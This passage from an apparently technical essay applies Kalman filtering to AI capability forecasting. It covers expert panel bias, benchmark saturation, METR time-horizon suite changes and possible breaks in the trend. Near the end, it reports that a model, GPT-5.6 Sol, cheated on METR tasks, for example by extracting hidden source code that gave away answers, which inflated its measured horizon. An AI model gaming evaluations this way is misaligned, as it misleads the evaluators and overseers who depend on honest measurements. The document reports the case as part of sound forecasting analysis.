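With K = 0.97 and r = 9, the actual standard deviation is 2.9. The forecaster's stated 95% range extends about 0.7 points either side of the estimate but contains the true trend only 18% of the time.

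There are other ways to get r wrong. Gabih, Kondakji and Wunderlich (2023), in *Power Utility Maximization with Expert Opinions at Fixed Arrival Times*, suggest calculating an analyst's error variance from a stated range, such as 90% confidence that a return lies between 6% and 10%. If a panel gave that range for the trend in points per year, and the forecaster used it without adjustment, r would be 1.48. A very cautious forecaster might instead treat the whole panel as one person, with an r of 36. The table shows the effect of each choice if the true r is 9.

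| Source of r | r used | Gain | Standard deviation the filter gives | Actual standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 independent experts | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.34 | 2.92 |
| A stated 90% range of ±2 | 1.48 | 0.78 | 1.07 | 2.43 |
| The true value | 9 | 0.48 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| A single expert | 36 | 0.28 | 3.19 | 2.39 |

A wrong value of r affects the estimate only modestly. The worst mistake in the table makes the actual error 40% larger than it needs to be, and using four times the true r makes it 15% larger. The stated uncertainty is much more sensitive to r, varying by a factor of more than nine while the actual error stays between 2.1 and 2.9. A forecaster who only wants a best guess can therefore use a rough value of r. Anyone who will act on the width of the range needs a more accurate one, and if in doubt should choose a value that is too high rather than too low.

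After several survey waves, most forecasters would notice a mistake as large as the one in the first row. The filter there predicts innovations with a standard deviation of 2.1, but their actual standard deviation is 4.6, so about 38% of surveys would fall outside the filter's 95% range.

To fix this, the forecaster has to raise r alone. The common factor from the last section, which scales all the variances together, would settle at about 5. That would raise the stated standard deviation only from 0.34 to 0.77 and leave the gain at 0.97, because q and r would keep the same ratio.

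Successive changes in the readings help separate survey error from movement in the trend, because a rise due to survey error tends to reverse at the next survey, while a rise in the trend does not. In the running example, one year's change in the readings has a correlation of −0.41 with the next year's. If r were 0.12, the correlation would be −0.03. It takes many surveys to tell these two values apart, and the method works only when each survey brings a new error. A panel that made the same mistake every year would look very accurate because its readings would be consistent.

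### Forecasts of the next five years

Decisions about AI usually depend on the level of capabilities in some future year, so we apply the earlier formula for the forecast variance of the level at both ends of the cycle. The next table gives the resulting standard deviation of the index in points, assuming that the forecaster knows its current level.

| Years ahead | Starting belief | Just before a yearly survey | Just after a yearly survey | Trend known exactly |
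|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 12.4 | 6.6 | 5.3 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 32.7 | 19.4 | 16.6 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 70.2 | 46.5 | 42.0 | 36.5 |

After the surveys, a five-year forecast has a standard deviation of 16.6 points. Perfect knowledge of today's trend would lower it only to 12.9, so the surveys have already achieved more than four-fifths of the reduction in uncertainty possible from measuring the present trend. The 95% range for the index in five years is still about 65 points wide, or about eight years of progress at 8 points per year.

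More frequent or larger surveys can do little about this. Even if each survey had fresh errors, which is an optimistic assumption, quarterly surveys would lower the five-year figure to 15.2 points and monthly ones to 14.4. Surveying 300 experts instead of 30 would lower it only from 16.8 points to 16.6.

The assumed drift matters far more. With q = 1 instead of 4, the five-year standard deviation after a yearly survey is 10.3 points, and with q = 16 it is 28.8. The few benchmark slopes available cannot rule out either value. A forecaster would probably learn more about 2031 by funding research into how often growth rates have changed in AI and comparable technologies than by funding a larger or more frequent survey.

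A wrong r also distorts long-range forecasts less than it distorts the estimate of today's trend. The forecaster who treats 300 correlated experts as independent would give a five-year standard deviation of 13.0 points when the actual one is 19.5. That range is a third too narrow but not absurd, because most of its width comes from q. One year ahead, the same forecaster would give 1.2 points when the actual figure is 3.1.

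Uncertainty about a fixed date still falls as the date approaches, because each survey reflects changes in the trend that earlier surveys could not have captured. If the forecaster continues the yearly surveys, the standard deviation for the index at the end of a given year is 16.6 points five years before that date, 5.3 points two years before and 2.4 points one year before. Most of this improvement comes too late for someone who has to decide now, such as about a power station or a law that will take five years to come into effect. Someone who can decide in stages gets more from the surveys, because later decisions can use surveys taken closer to the date.

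## Experts who share a bias

The calculations so far have mostly given each survey a fresh error. Suppose instead that the experts always put the trend b points per year too low. Each reading is then

y = g − b + e.

Let B be the average amount by which the forecaster's estimate is too low. An update with gain K changes it to

new B = (1 − K)B + Kb.

Each survey closes a share K of the gap between B and b, and under a random walk the gap does not widen again before the next survey. With an invented b of 3, the estimate in the running example is 2.4 points too low after the first survey, 2.7 after the second and 2.9 after the third. By then the starting belief, the only input that did not come from the panel, has a weight of 4%. If the surveys continue, the error approaches 3 points.

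None of the variance formulas contain b, so the reported standard deviation still settles at 2.08. The forecaster's estimate is on average 3 points too low, and the 90% interval extends 3.4 points either side of it, so the interval contains the true trend only 58% of the time. In nearly all the misses, the trend is above the top of the interval.

More frequent surveys make this worse. The next table assumes each survey has its own random error in addition to the constant bias. The third column is the square root of the average squared error.

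| Surveys per year | Reported standard deviation | Typical actual error | How often a 90% interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.08 | 3.65 | 58% |
| 4 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 41% |
| 12 | 1.25 | 3.25 | 23% |

The estimate improves slightly from row to row, but the forecaster's confidence grows much faster. As with a wrong r, long-range forecasts are affected less. The bias puts a five-year forecast of the index 15 points too low, but the forecast's 90% interval still contains the outcome 76% of the time.

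The finance results in earlier sections assume that experts have no shared bias. Sass and colleagues, for instance, define expert opinions as unbiased estimates of the growth rates. Davis and Lleo (2020), in *Debiased expert forecasts in continuous-time asset allocation*, drop that assumption and remove the experts' biases before using their forecasts.

A trend that returns to a long-run value passes on less of the bias. Between surveys, the pull towards δ shrinks B by the usual factor e^(−αΔ), so it settles at

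B = Kb/(1 − (1 − K)e^(−αΔ)).

In the model that Gabih and colleagues used, with α = 0.2 and yearly surveys, K is 0.38 and B is 2.3, or 77% of the experts' 3-point bias. With a weaker pull toward δ (α = 0.05), B is 94% of the bias. This reduction depends on knowing δ independently of the panel. If a forecaster uses the panel's long-range answers as weak evidence about δ, as an earlier section suggested, and those answers are also 3 points too low, B rises to the full 3 points.

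### Why surveys alone cannot reveal it

When a forecaster used an r that was far too small, the mistake soon showed up in the innovations, but they don't reveal a constant bias. Once the estimate is 3 points too low, the prediction of the next survey and the reading itself are both too low by the same amount, so the innovations average zero and have the variance that the filter predicts.

Surveys measure only the sum of the trend and the panel's bias. If the trend had been 3 points higher throughout its history and the panel 3 points more pessimistic, every reading would have been the same. Even a hundred years of surveys could not show whether the panel is accurate and the trend is 8, or the panel is 3 points too pessimistic and the trend is 11.

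The forecaster can learn only a little about the bias, and that little comes from prior beliefs. Suppose the bias is 0 ± 3 and the starting trend is 8 ± 6. Even if the surveys revealed the sum of the two exactly, the variance of the bias would fall only from 9 to 7.2. The mean-reverting model does better only if the assumed δ is accurate. In that model, the long-run average of the readings approaches δ − b, and the forecaster estimates b by subtracting this average from δ, so any error in the assumed δ carries over to the estimate.

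Gyroscopes present the same problem. A gyroscope on a robot arm measures the speed of rotation plus a slowly changing bias, and *Invariant Stochastic Filtering on SE(3) for Inertial-Encoder State Estimation* (2026) points out that its readings do not separate the two. Adding a sensor that measures the joint's angle separates them, because the angle is the accumulated rotation. When the angle readings stop, the method also stops updating its estimate of the bias. A capability trend is also a rate, and the level of the index is its accumulated total, so benchmark results can help separate the trend from the experts' shared bias in the same way.

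### Tracking the bias as well as the trend

The natural step is to make the bias a second hidden state. Friedland (1969), in *Treatment of Bias in Recursive Filtering*, showed that this needs little extra machinery. The forecaster runs the ordinary filter as if there were no bias, estimates the bias from the gaps between readings and predictions, and then corrects the result:

corrected trend = ordinary estimate + V × estimated bias.

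V is the covariance of the trend and the bias divided by the variance of the bias. When surveys are the only evidence, V settles at 1 for the random walk and 0.77 for the mean-reverting example, so all of the bias enters the trend estimate in the first case and 77% of it in the second. The method still needs evidence that separates the bias from the trend.

Suppose benchmarks also provide an unbiased yearly reading of the trend, with the same error variance of 9. A forecaster who doesn't suspect bias gives the two readings equal weight, so the estimate is 1.5 points too low instead of 3. The reported standard deviation falls to 1.64, and the 90% interval contains the truth 76% of the time. But adding the biased survey raises the typical error to 2.2, from 2.1 with the benchmarks alone. With these numbers, adding an uncorrected survey reduces the error only if the survey's bias is less than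 about 2.6 points.

The two readings are more useful for estimating the bias. Subtracting the survey from the benchmark cancels the trend and leaves b plus two independent errors, with a variance of 18. This is now an ordinary problem of estimating a constant from noisy measurements, as *notes on separate bias estimation* (1978) observes. After m yearly comparisons the standard error is

√(18/m),

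which is 4.2 after one year and 1.9 after five. A bias of 3 would take eight years to reach twice its standard error. A forecaster who began by thinking the bias was 0 ± 3, and then saw an average gap of 3 over five years, should put it at 2.1 ± 1.6.

Resolved questions provide similar evidence about the bias. If experts forecast the index one year ahead, their miss combines the bias, the survey error, any shifts in the trend during the year and the errors in two index scores. With q = 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5 points for each score, the parts other than the bias have a combined variance of about 15, slightly less than the 18 above. A survey with several resolved questions would seem to reveal the bias faster, but only if the misses have separate causes.

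All of this assumes that the benchmark is unbiased. That is true by definition if the trend being forecast is the growth of the index. If the forecaster cares about something broader, such as the ability to do research, the benchmark may also be biased, because companies train models to do well on popular tests. The comparison then gives the difference between the experts' bias and the benchmark's.

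A forecaster without a second source can at least report an interval that allows for the bias. *Kalman Filters with Uncompensated Biases* (Zanetti and Bishop, 2017) describes a filter that never estimates the bias but includes its variance in the total, and shows that this is equivalent to an older method, the Schmidt consider filter. If the bias has mean 0 and standard deviation 3, the variance after a yearly survey settles at 4.32 + 9 = 13.3, a standard deviation of 3.65. The 90% interval widens to ±6.0 points and contains the true value 93% of the time when the panel is 3 points too low. The five-year forecast of the index widens from ±16.6 to ±22.4. The estimate hardly changes in the long run, though early surveys get less weight. The first has a gain of 0.67 instead of 0.80, because the starting belief does not share the panel's bias.

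### Biases that do not stay constant

A constant bias is easier to estimate than a drifting one. If the bias drifts by a typical 1 point per year, old comparisons between surveys and benchmarks go out of date, and the standard error of the bias never falls below about 1.9 points. A century of data would then be worth about as much as five years of data on a constant bias. Friedland (1976), in *Recursive Filtering in the Presence of Biases with Irreducible Uncertainty*, assumes that the filter cannot reduce the variance of the bias, which shortens the calculation.

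Asking experts for dates can by itself produce a bias that changes over time. Sarma and colleagues mention that forecasts have historically tended to place artificial general intelligence roughly 15 to 25 years away, and leave open whether the recent shortening of forecasts breaks with that tendency. Suppose a panel always says 20 years. If the threshold is 160 points away, that answer implies a trend of 8 points per year. After ten years of steady growth at 8 points per year, the threshold is 80 points away and the same answer implies a trend of 4. The panel's bias has gone from zero to 4 points per year.

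Other experts revise their answers, but too slowly. Suppose a panel moves only halfway each year from its previous answer towards the current trend. With q = 4, the lag has a standard deviation of 1.2 points per year, or 2.3 if the panel moves only a quarter of the way. This error averages zero over a long period if the trend rises and falls equally, but it can persist for years, and the panel's answers are always too low while the trend is accelerating. For the panel that moves halfway, doubling this year's answer and subtracting last year's would remove the lag, which has a variance of only 1.3, but would raise the survey's error variance from 9 to 45.

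The evidence on how fast AI forecasters revise is mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, to rate AI's effect on society by 2040 on a scale of technological importance that runs up to 10. The experts' average rose by 0.20 and the superforecasters' by 0.39, and about three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer. They may have been slow to update, or nine months of news may have had little bearing on 2040. In another survey, forecasters seem to have overreacted. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was about 30% below the eventual result before OpenAI announced its o3 model in late 2024, and about 10% above it afterwards.

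Recruitment can also bias a panel. Suppose half of all experts expect 10 points of growth per year and half expect 6, and the first group is three times as likely to answer. The panel's average is then 9 instead of 8, however many people take part. The respondents in Epoch AI's data were recruited mainly through social media posts and a newsletter by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were hardly typical of AI researchers, let alone the public.

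The known views of such a panel may not predict its errors, so they may be a poor basis for correcting its forecasts. In the AI Digest survey, people with earlier timelines tended to forecast higher benchmark scores but were about as accurate as everyone else, and the small difference favoured people with later timelines (p = 0.39). In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risks.

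### Which way the forecasts have missed

That tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, provides some of the clearest evidence of underestimation. It brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts, who forecast 172 questions on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

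| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each figure is the chance of progress at least this fast, a well-calibrated group's figures would average about 50% over many questions. If the four questions were independent, an average as low as the superforecasters' would occur about once in a thousand times, and one as low as the experts' about four times in a hundred. But the questions were not independent, because better language models raised all the scores. In the extreme case, where the four questions count as one, the chances rise to about one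 in ten for the superforecasters and one in four for the experts.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The median expert expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove 0.60 million tonnes a year, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So these forecasters did not underestimate technology in general, and the same correction would not work for every subject.

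The two groups had similar accuracy overall, and their individual members did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but it did not clearly beat that rule either. A forecaster who already extrapolates from benchmarks therefore cannot count on a panel to correct the extrapolation.

In the AI Digest survey, which gave different results, 421 respondents forecast AI's progress to the end of 2025. The last column below is the progress they expected divided by the progress that occurred. For the four benchmarks scored in percentages, progress is the change in ln(p/(1 − p)), as in the earlier conversion of scores to trends.

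| Benchmark | Score when asked | Median forecast | Actual score | Expected progress ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 2.1 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.5 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.7 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

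The respondents expected twice as much progress as occurred on SWE-bench Verified and half as much on Cybench. The geometric mean of the five ratios comparing expected with actual progress is 0.93. If the true trend were 8 points per year, this would mean a bias of about half a point per year. If the five ratios are treated as independent, the 95% range for the ratio is 0.5 to 1.8, so the bias could be large in either direction.

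Each big miss also has its own explanation. On Cybench, some respondents reasoned that companies would avoid reporting high scores that made their models look dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, the models Epoch AI had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems, so a forecast of 88% for one model was close to a practical ceiling. The starting scores are uncertain too. The survey originally displayed a starting score of 55% for SWE-bench Verified and updated it several weeks later. With the lower starting score of 55%, the ratio would be 1.4 instead of 2.1.

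Respondents could also give 80% intervals for their forecasts, and between 110 and 150 did so for each question. The share of intervals that contained the actual result averaged 81% over the five benchmarks, ranging from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified. So the respondents were about as uncertain as they should have been, although five outcomes are a small test, even with more than 100 intervals for each.

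The respondents' revenue forecasts were much less accurate. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Some of this error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion when the correct one was about $6.4 billion. Applying the same growth to the correct figure would have given about $22 billion, reducing the error by 40%. The respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem when about 0.6% did.

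More recent forecasts have mostly been too low. In the LEAP survey of November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that later scores may be lower because the problem set changes, but the question will still resolve at 33% or more because only the best score counts.

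That miss looks smaller when measured in problems solved. A reader commented on the Institute's post that the set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, whereas the earlier leaders had solved one each, and three different problems between them. A score of five out of 15 is compatible with an underlying success rate from about 15% to 58%. The best score across many models and several small problem sets also tends to include some luck, which the panel may not have allowed for. But LEAP's 2026 forecast for METR's time horizon was also nearly met within weeks, so the error was not limited to one small benchmark.

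Writers who look back over longer periods also find underestimation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes forecasting contests by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, in which forecasters repeatedly expected too little progress on benchmarks and experts expected even less. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews 18 months of forecasts, including his own, and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and experts somewhat less. He finds that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months. Experts underestimated progress more than other forecasters in the first review but less in the second, so a standard correction for each group would be hard to justify.

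### Whether to correct the panel

Past forecasts of AI capabilities suggest that a panel's estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. They don't justify adding a fixed number of points to every survey, because the errors vary in size and sometimes in direction, and errors on questions that resolve in the same year share causes. Five errors with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 provide less information about the average bias than two independent errors would.

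A correction also makes the estimate worse if it is more than twice the true bias. Adding 3 points to the estimate of a panel that is only 1 point too low leaves it 2 points too high. Suppose a forecaster gives odds of three to one that the panel is 3 points too low rather than 3 points too high. The best correction is 1.5 points, the average of the two possibilities weighted by their odds, which leaves the bias with a variance of 6.75. The standard deviation of the trend after a yearly survey would be 3.3, compared with 3.65 without the correction and 2.08 for someone who ignored bias. Even fairly strong evidence about the direction of the bias therefore narrows the interval only slightly.

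Panelists may also correct the bias themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute has reported that experts underestimate benchmark progress, and some panelists have presumably read this. If they raise their answers in response, a forecaster who still adds the old correction will overcorrect. This is a good reason to let the bias change over time in the model, with a starting value slightly on the low side and a wide spread, and to revise it as questions resolve.

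Other expert surveys do use a single correction. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who survey experts about American democracy, applies a "pessimism calibration" to its panel's forecasts. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows the corrected forecasts alongside the original medians. AI forecasters who correct their panels should do the same, so that readers who disagree with the correction can remove it.

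## Trends that accelerate, saturate or break

Even a panel with no bias can leave the estimate too low if the trend itself keeps rising, because under a random walk the filter predicts no change between surveys. Suppose that the trend in fact rises by a points per year, every year. Let B be the average amount by which the estimate is too low just after a yearly survey. By the next survey the gap has grown to B + a, and the update closes a share K of it, where K is the gain:

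new B = (1 − K)(B + a).

The lag stops growing when the new B equals the old one, at

B = a(1 − K)/K.

In the running example, K settles at 0.48. If a is 2 (again an invented number), the estimate is 2.2 points per year too low just after each survey and 4.2 too low just before the next.

Unlike a constant bias, this lag is visible in the innovations, which average 4.2 points instead of zero. But a single innovation has a standard deviation of 4.2 points, so one or two high readings are weak evidence of acceleration. If the acceleration began when the filter was in its steady state, six surveys would pass before the average innovation was two standard errors above zero.

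Long forecasts have larger errors than the estimate of today's trend. The lag makes a five-year forecast of the index 11 points too low, and future acceleration makes it another 25 points too low. This acceleration adds ah²/2 over h years. The total error of 36 points is more than twice the filter's reported standard deviation of 16.6.

Raising q from 4 to 16 would increase the gain to 0.71 and cut the lag to 0.8, but the forecast would still leave out the 25 points. To include them, the forecaster has to make the acceleration a second hidden state:

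g(t + Δ) = g(t) + aΔ + w

a(t + Δ) = a(t) + v,

where w and v are random shifts. The predict step now raises the trend by the estimated acceleration, and the lag disappears once the filter has learned a. The forecast variance of the level becomes

h²P + h³C + h⁴A/4 + qh³/3 + sh⁵/20,

where P and A are the variances of the trend and the acceleration, C is their covariance, and s is the variance that unpredictable change adds to the acceleration each year. The table gives the standard deviation of the index just after a yearly survey, with an invented s of 1.

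| Years ahead | Trend only | Trend and acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 33.5 |
| 10 | 42.0 | 125 |

Including acceleration as an extra state adds little uncertainty to forecasts one or two years ahead. At five years, it makes the forecast slightly wider than the one based on the starting belief before any survey, because the effect of a small error in the acceleration grows with the square of the horizon. A compromise is to let the estimated acceleration fade towards zero over a few years, as in an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process.

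### Doublings that get shorter

On a measure such as METR's time horizon, a steady trend means that every doubling takes the same time. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. All the doublings together take

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months,

so the horizon becomes infinite in finite time. At every point on this curve, the next doubling takes a tenth of the time that remains.

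At first the curve looks almost the same as a steady one. Its first four doublings take 13.8 months instead of 16. By then a steady series would have completed 3.4 doublings, so the two horizons would differ by a factor of about 1.5. METR (2026) puts the error bars on a measured horizon at about a factor of 2 in each direction, and wider for recent models. Small differences in the rate of shortening also move the end date a long way:

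| Each doubling is shorter by | Time for four doublings | Time until the curve reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.0 months | never |
| 5% | 14.8 months | 80 months |
| 10% | 13.8 months | 40 months |
| 15% | 12.7 months | 27 months |

The AI Futures Project uses curves of this kind in its forecasts. A reasonable argument for them is that steady doubling can't continue all the way to a system that could do any task a person can do, however long, because such a system would have no finite time horizon. But we can't infer from this argument when the doublings start to shorten or how fast, and the table suggests that we can't infer it from early data either. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

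Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects to both the measure and the curve. He cites OpenAI's data on research tasks that its own staff give to AI systems, where the task length at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. He attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks with a clear right answer, while real work is messier. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes nearly the opposite view. He cites METR's finding that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, and considers this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline.

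Both could be right, since one describes messy work inside OpenAI and the other describes an index of benchmark scores at Anthropic. Naam's comparison also covers only a few months. I take it as good evidence that the horizon is lower on real work, but weaker evidence about its growth rate.

### When the measure runs out

A slowdown in scores may mean that progress has slowed or that the test has become too easy. Suppose a model's capability, measured as the logit of its score p, ln(p/(1 − p)), rises by 1 every year. The second and third columns below show the results on a perfect test. The last two show the results for the same models on a test where 5% of the questions have a wrong answer key, so that no model can score above 95%.

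| Year | Score | Logit | Score with faulty questions | Logit of that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 47.5% | −0.10 |
| 1 | 73% | 1 | 69.5% | 0.82 |
| 2 | 88% | 2 | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| 3 | 95% | 3 | 90.5% | 2.25 |
| 4 | 98% | 4 | 93.3% | 2.63 |

The raw score gains 23 points in the first year and 3 in the last, even though underlying progress has not slowed. Using the logit removes this apparent slowdown on the perfect test. On the faulty one, the logit's yearly gain still shrinks from 0.92 to 0.38, because the formula assumes a ceiling of 100%. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) corrects for this on one benchmark by subtracting the score that guessing would earn, then dividing by the difference between that score and the highest possible score. This correction requires knowing both limits, and the upper one is often uncertain until models approach it.

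The logit also magnifies noise at high scores. With 100 questions, sampling error gives the logit a standard error of 0.20 at a score of 50% and 0.75 at 98%. The measurement variance r should therefore rise as scores approach 100%.

The best way to tell whether a test is saturated or progress has slowed is to look at a harder test. If scores level off on the old test but keep rising on one with room for improvement, the old test is saturated. If they slow on every test with room for improvement, the trend has probably slowed. A joint scale such as the Epoch index makes this comparison automatically, but it is least reliable for new tests. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the hardest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet.

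METR's time horizon has no maximum score, but the length of the tasks in its suite limits what it can measure. None of the roughly 230 tasks in the suite that METR described in March 2026 takes a person more than 30 hours. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the length of the rest. With so few long tasks, the estimates also depend on which curve is fitted to the results. For recent models, other reasonable fits lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

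The next month OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed how unreliable they can be. The model cheated, by METR's definition, more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) reports three values for its 50% horizon, which differ only in how they treat these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
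|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The lowest and highest values are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. METR considers none of the three values robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. That judgement seems sensible, but a forecaster can't enter it in the filter as a new reading of the trend, because it is partly based on the trend.

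A forecaster can still use a reading that has hit the ceiling by treating it as a lower bound. Suppose the forecaster expects a new model's horizon to be 16 hours, with a standard deviation of one doubling, and learns only that it is at least 16. Ignoring measurement error, the best guess rises by 0.8 doublings, to about 28 hours, and the standard deviation falls to 0.6 doublings. If the forecaster had expected 32 hours, the same news would raise the guess by only 0.3 doublings. Once the frontier is well past the ceiling, such readings add almost no information, and uncertainty grows as if there were no readings.

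METR has since extended its suite with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents this November update. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

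### Changing the ruler

A new test can measure more capable models, but it may also change the estimated trend. In January 2026, METR (2026) added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and revised 53. The estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend.

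In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public evidence on AI progress up to August 2026. For seven models that METR had measured on both its old and new test suites, he regressed the logarithm of the horizon on the new suite on the logarithm of the horizon on the old one. The slope was 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so one doubling on the old suite corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one. If the true trend were a steady 2 doublings per year on the old suite, a forecaster who joined the two series would see the rate rise to 2.4 doublings per year at the changeover and might call it an acceleration. It is safer to give each version of a test its own offset and slope in the measurement equation. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% difference in slope would take about 31 models tested on both suites.

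The choice of scale can matter even more. Six models in the audit had scores on both MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope between the two tests was 0.98 in logits, which is compatible with a simple shift in difficulty, but 1.31 in raw percentages and 1.98 in logarithms of the score.

The audit also shows how narrow the evidence is. Of 71 quantitative results, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme, and Costa puts the diversity of the whole record at the equivalent of 1.85 equally represented sources. The METR results share tasks and scoring rules, so their errors are correlated, as a panel's are. Only 7 of the 62 AI systems had both a time horizon and an estimate of training compute (the amount of computation used to train them), so a forecaster who saw the horizon's growth slow would struggle to check whether growth in compute had slowed too. Costa chose the systems himself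 and does not claim that they represent all AI releases, so the overall pattern matters more than the exact percentages.

### A break in 2024

The clearest candidate for a sudden change in the trend is spring 2024. Epoch AI took the 17 models that had set a record on its index between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break. It tried 5,000 dates for the break and kept the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 after it, an increase of almost 90%.

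Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using the AIC and the BIC, standard scores that penalise extra parameters. Two lines scored better on both. The BIC difference corresponds to a Bayes factor of 5.7, so the data are 5.7 times as probable with a break as without one. That would raise a 50% belief in a break to 85%, and a 10% belief to 39%. When Epoch AI resampled the record-setting models at random, two lines scored better than one in 90% of samples on the AIC and about 80% on the BIC.

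So a break is likely, but its date and size are uncertain. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the speed-up from 1.3 to 3.1 times. The same method applied to METR's horizons gives a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024. As Ho and colleagues acknowledge, a real acceleration may also be gradual, and a method that fits a single break will still give it a date.

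Epoch AI later tested eight curves, including a hyperbolic one, on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to the early data, scored its predictions for later models, then added one more observation and repeated the process. On three measures, two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all the others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, so Epoch AI does not claim a precise growth rate. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

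This is a stronger test than fitting the whole series at once, but it still benefits from hindsight. A forecaster in autumn 2024 would have had to decide to fit a separate trend line to reasoning models when only one or two existed.

Forecasters who suspect that a trend has broken usually discard older data. METR's doubling times show how much a forecast depends on the cutoff they choose. The last two columns extrapolate each rate from a horizon of 16 hours.

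| Data since | Doubling time | Doublings per year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 197 days | 1.9 | 58 hours | 210 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 | 111 hours | 770 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 | 278 hours | 4,800 hours |

The forecasts for two years ahead range from about five working weeks to more than two working years. Each row's data include all the data in the rows below it, and the 2019 figure uses the old suite for the earliest models, so the rows are not independent evidence of steady acceleration. Choosing a window is a crude way of choosing q, because it gives older data either full weight or none.

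Another break may have followed in October 2025, at least at Anthropic. METR examined the company's internal data for eleven weeks, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes its estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have since grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's caveats. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

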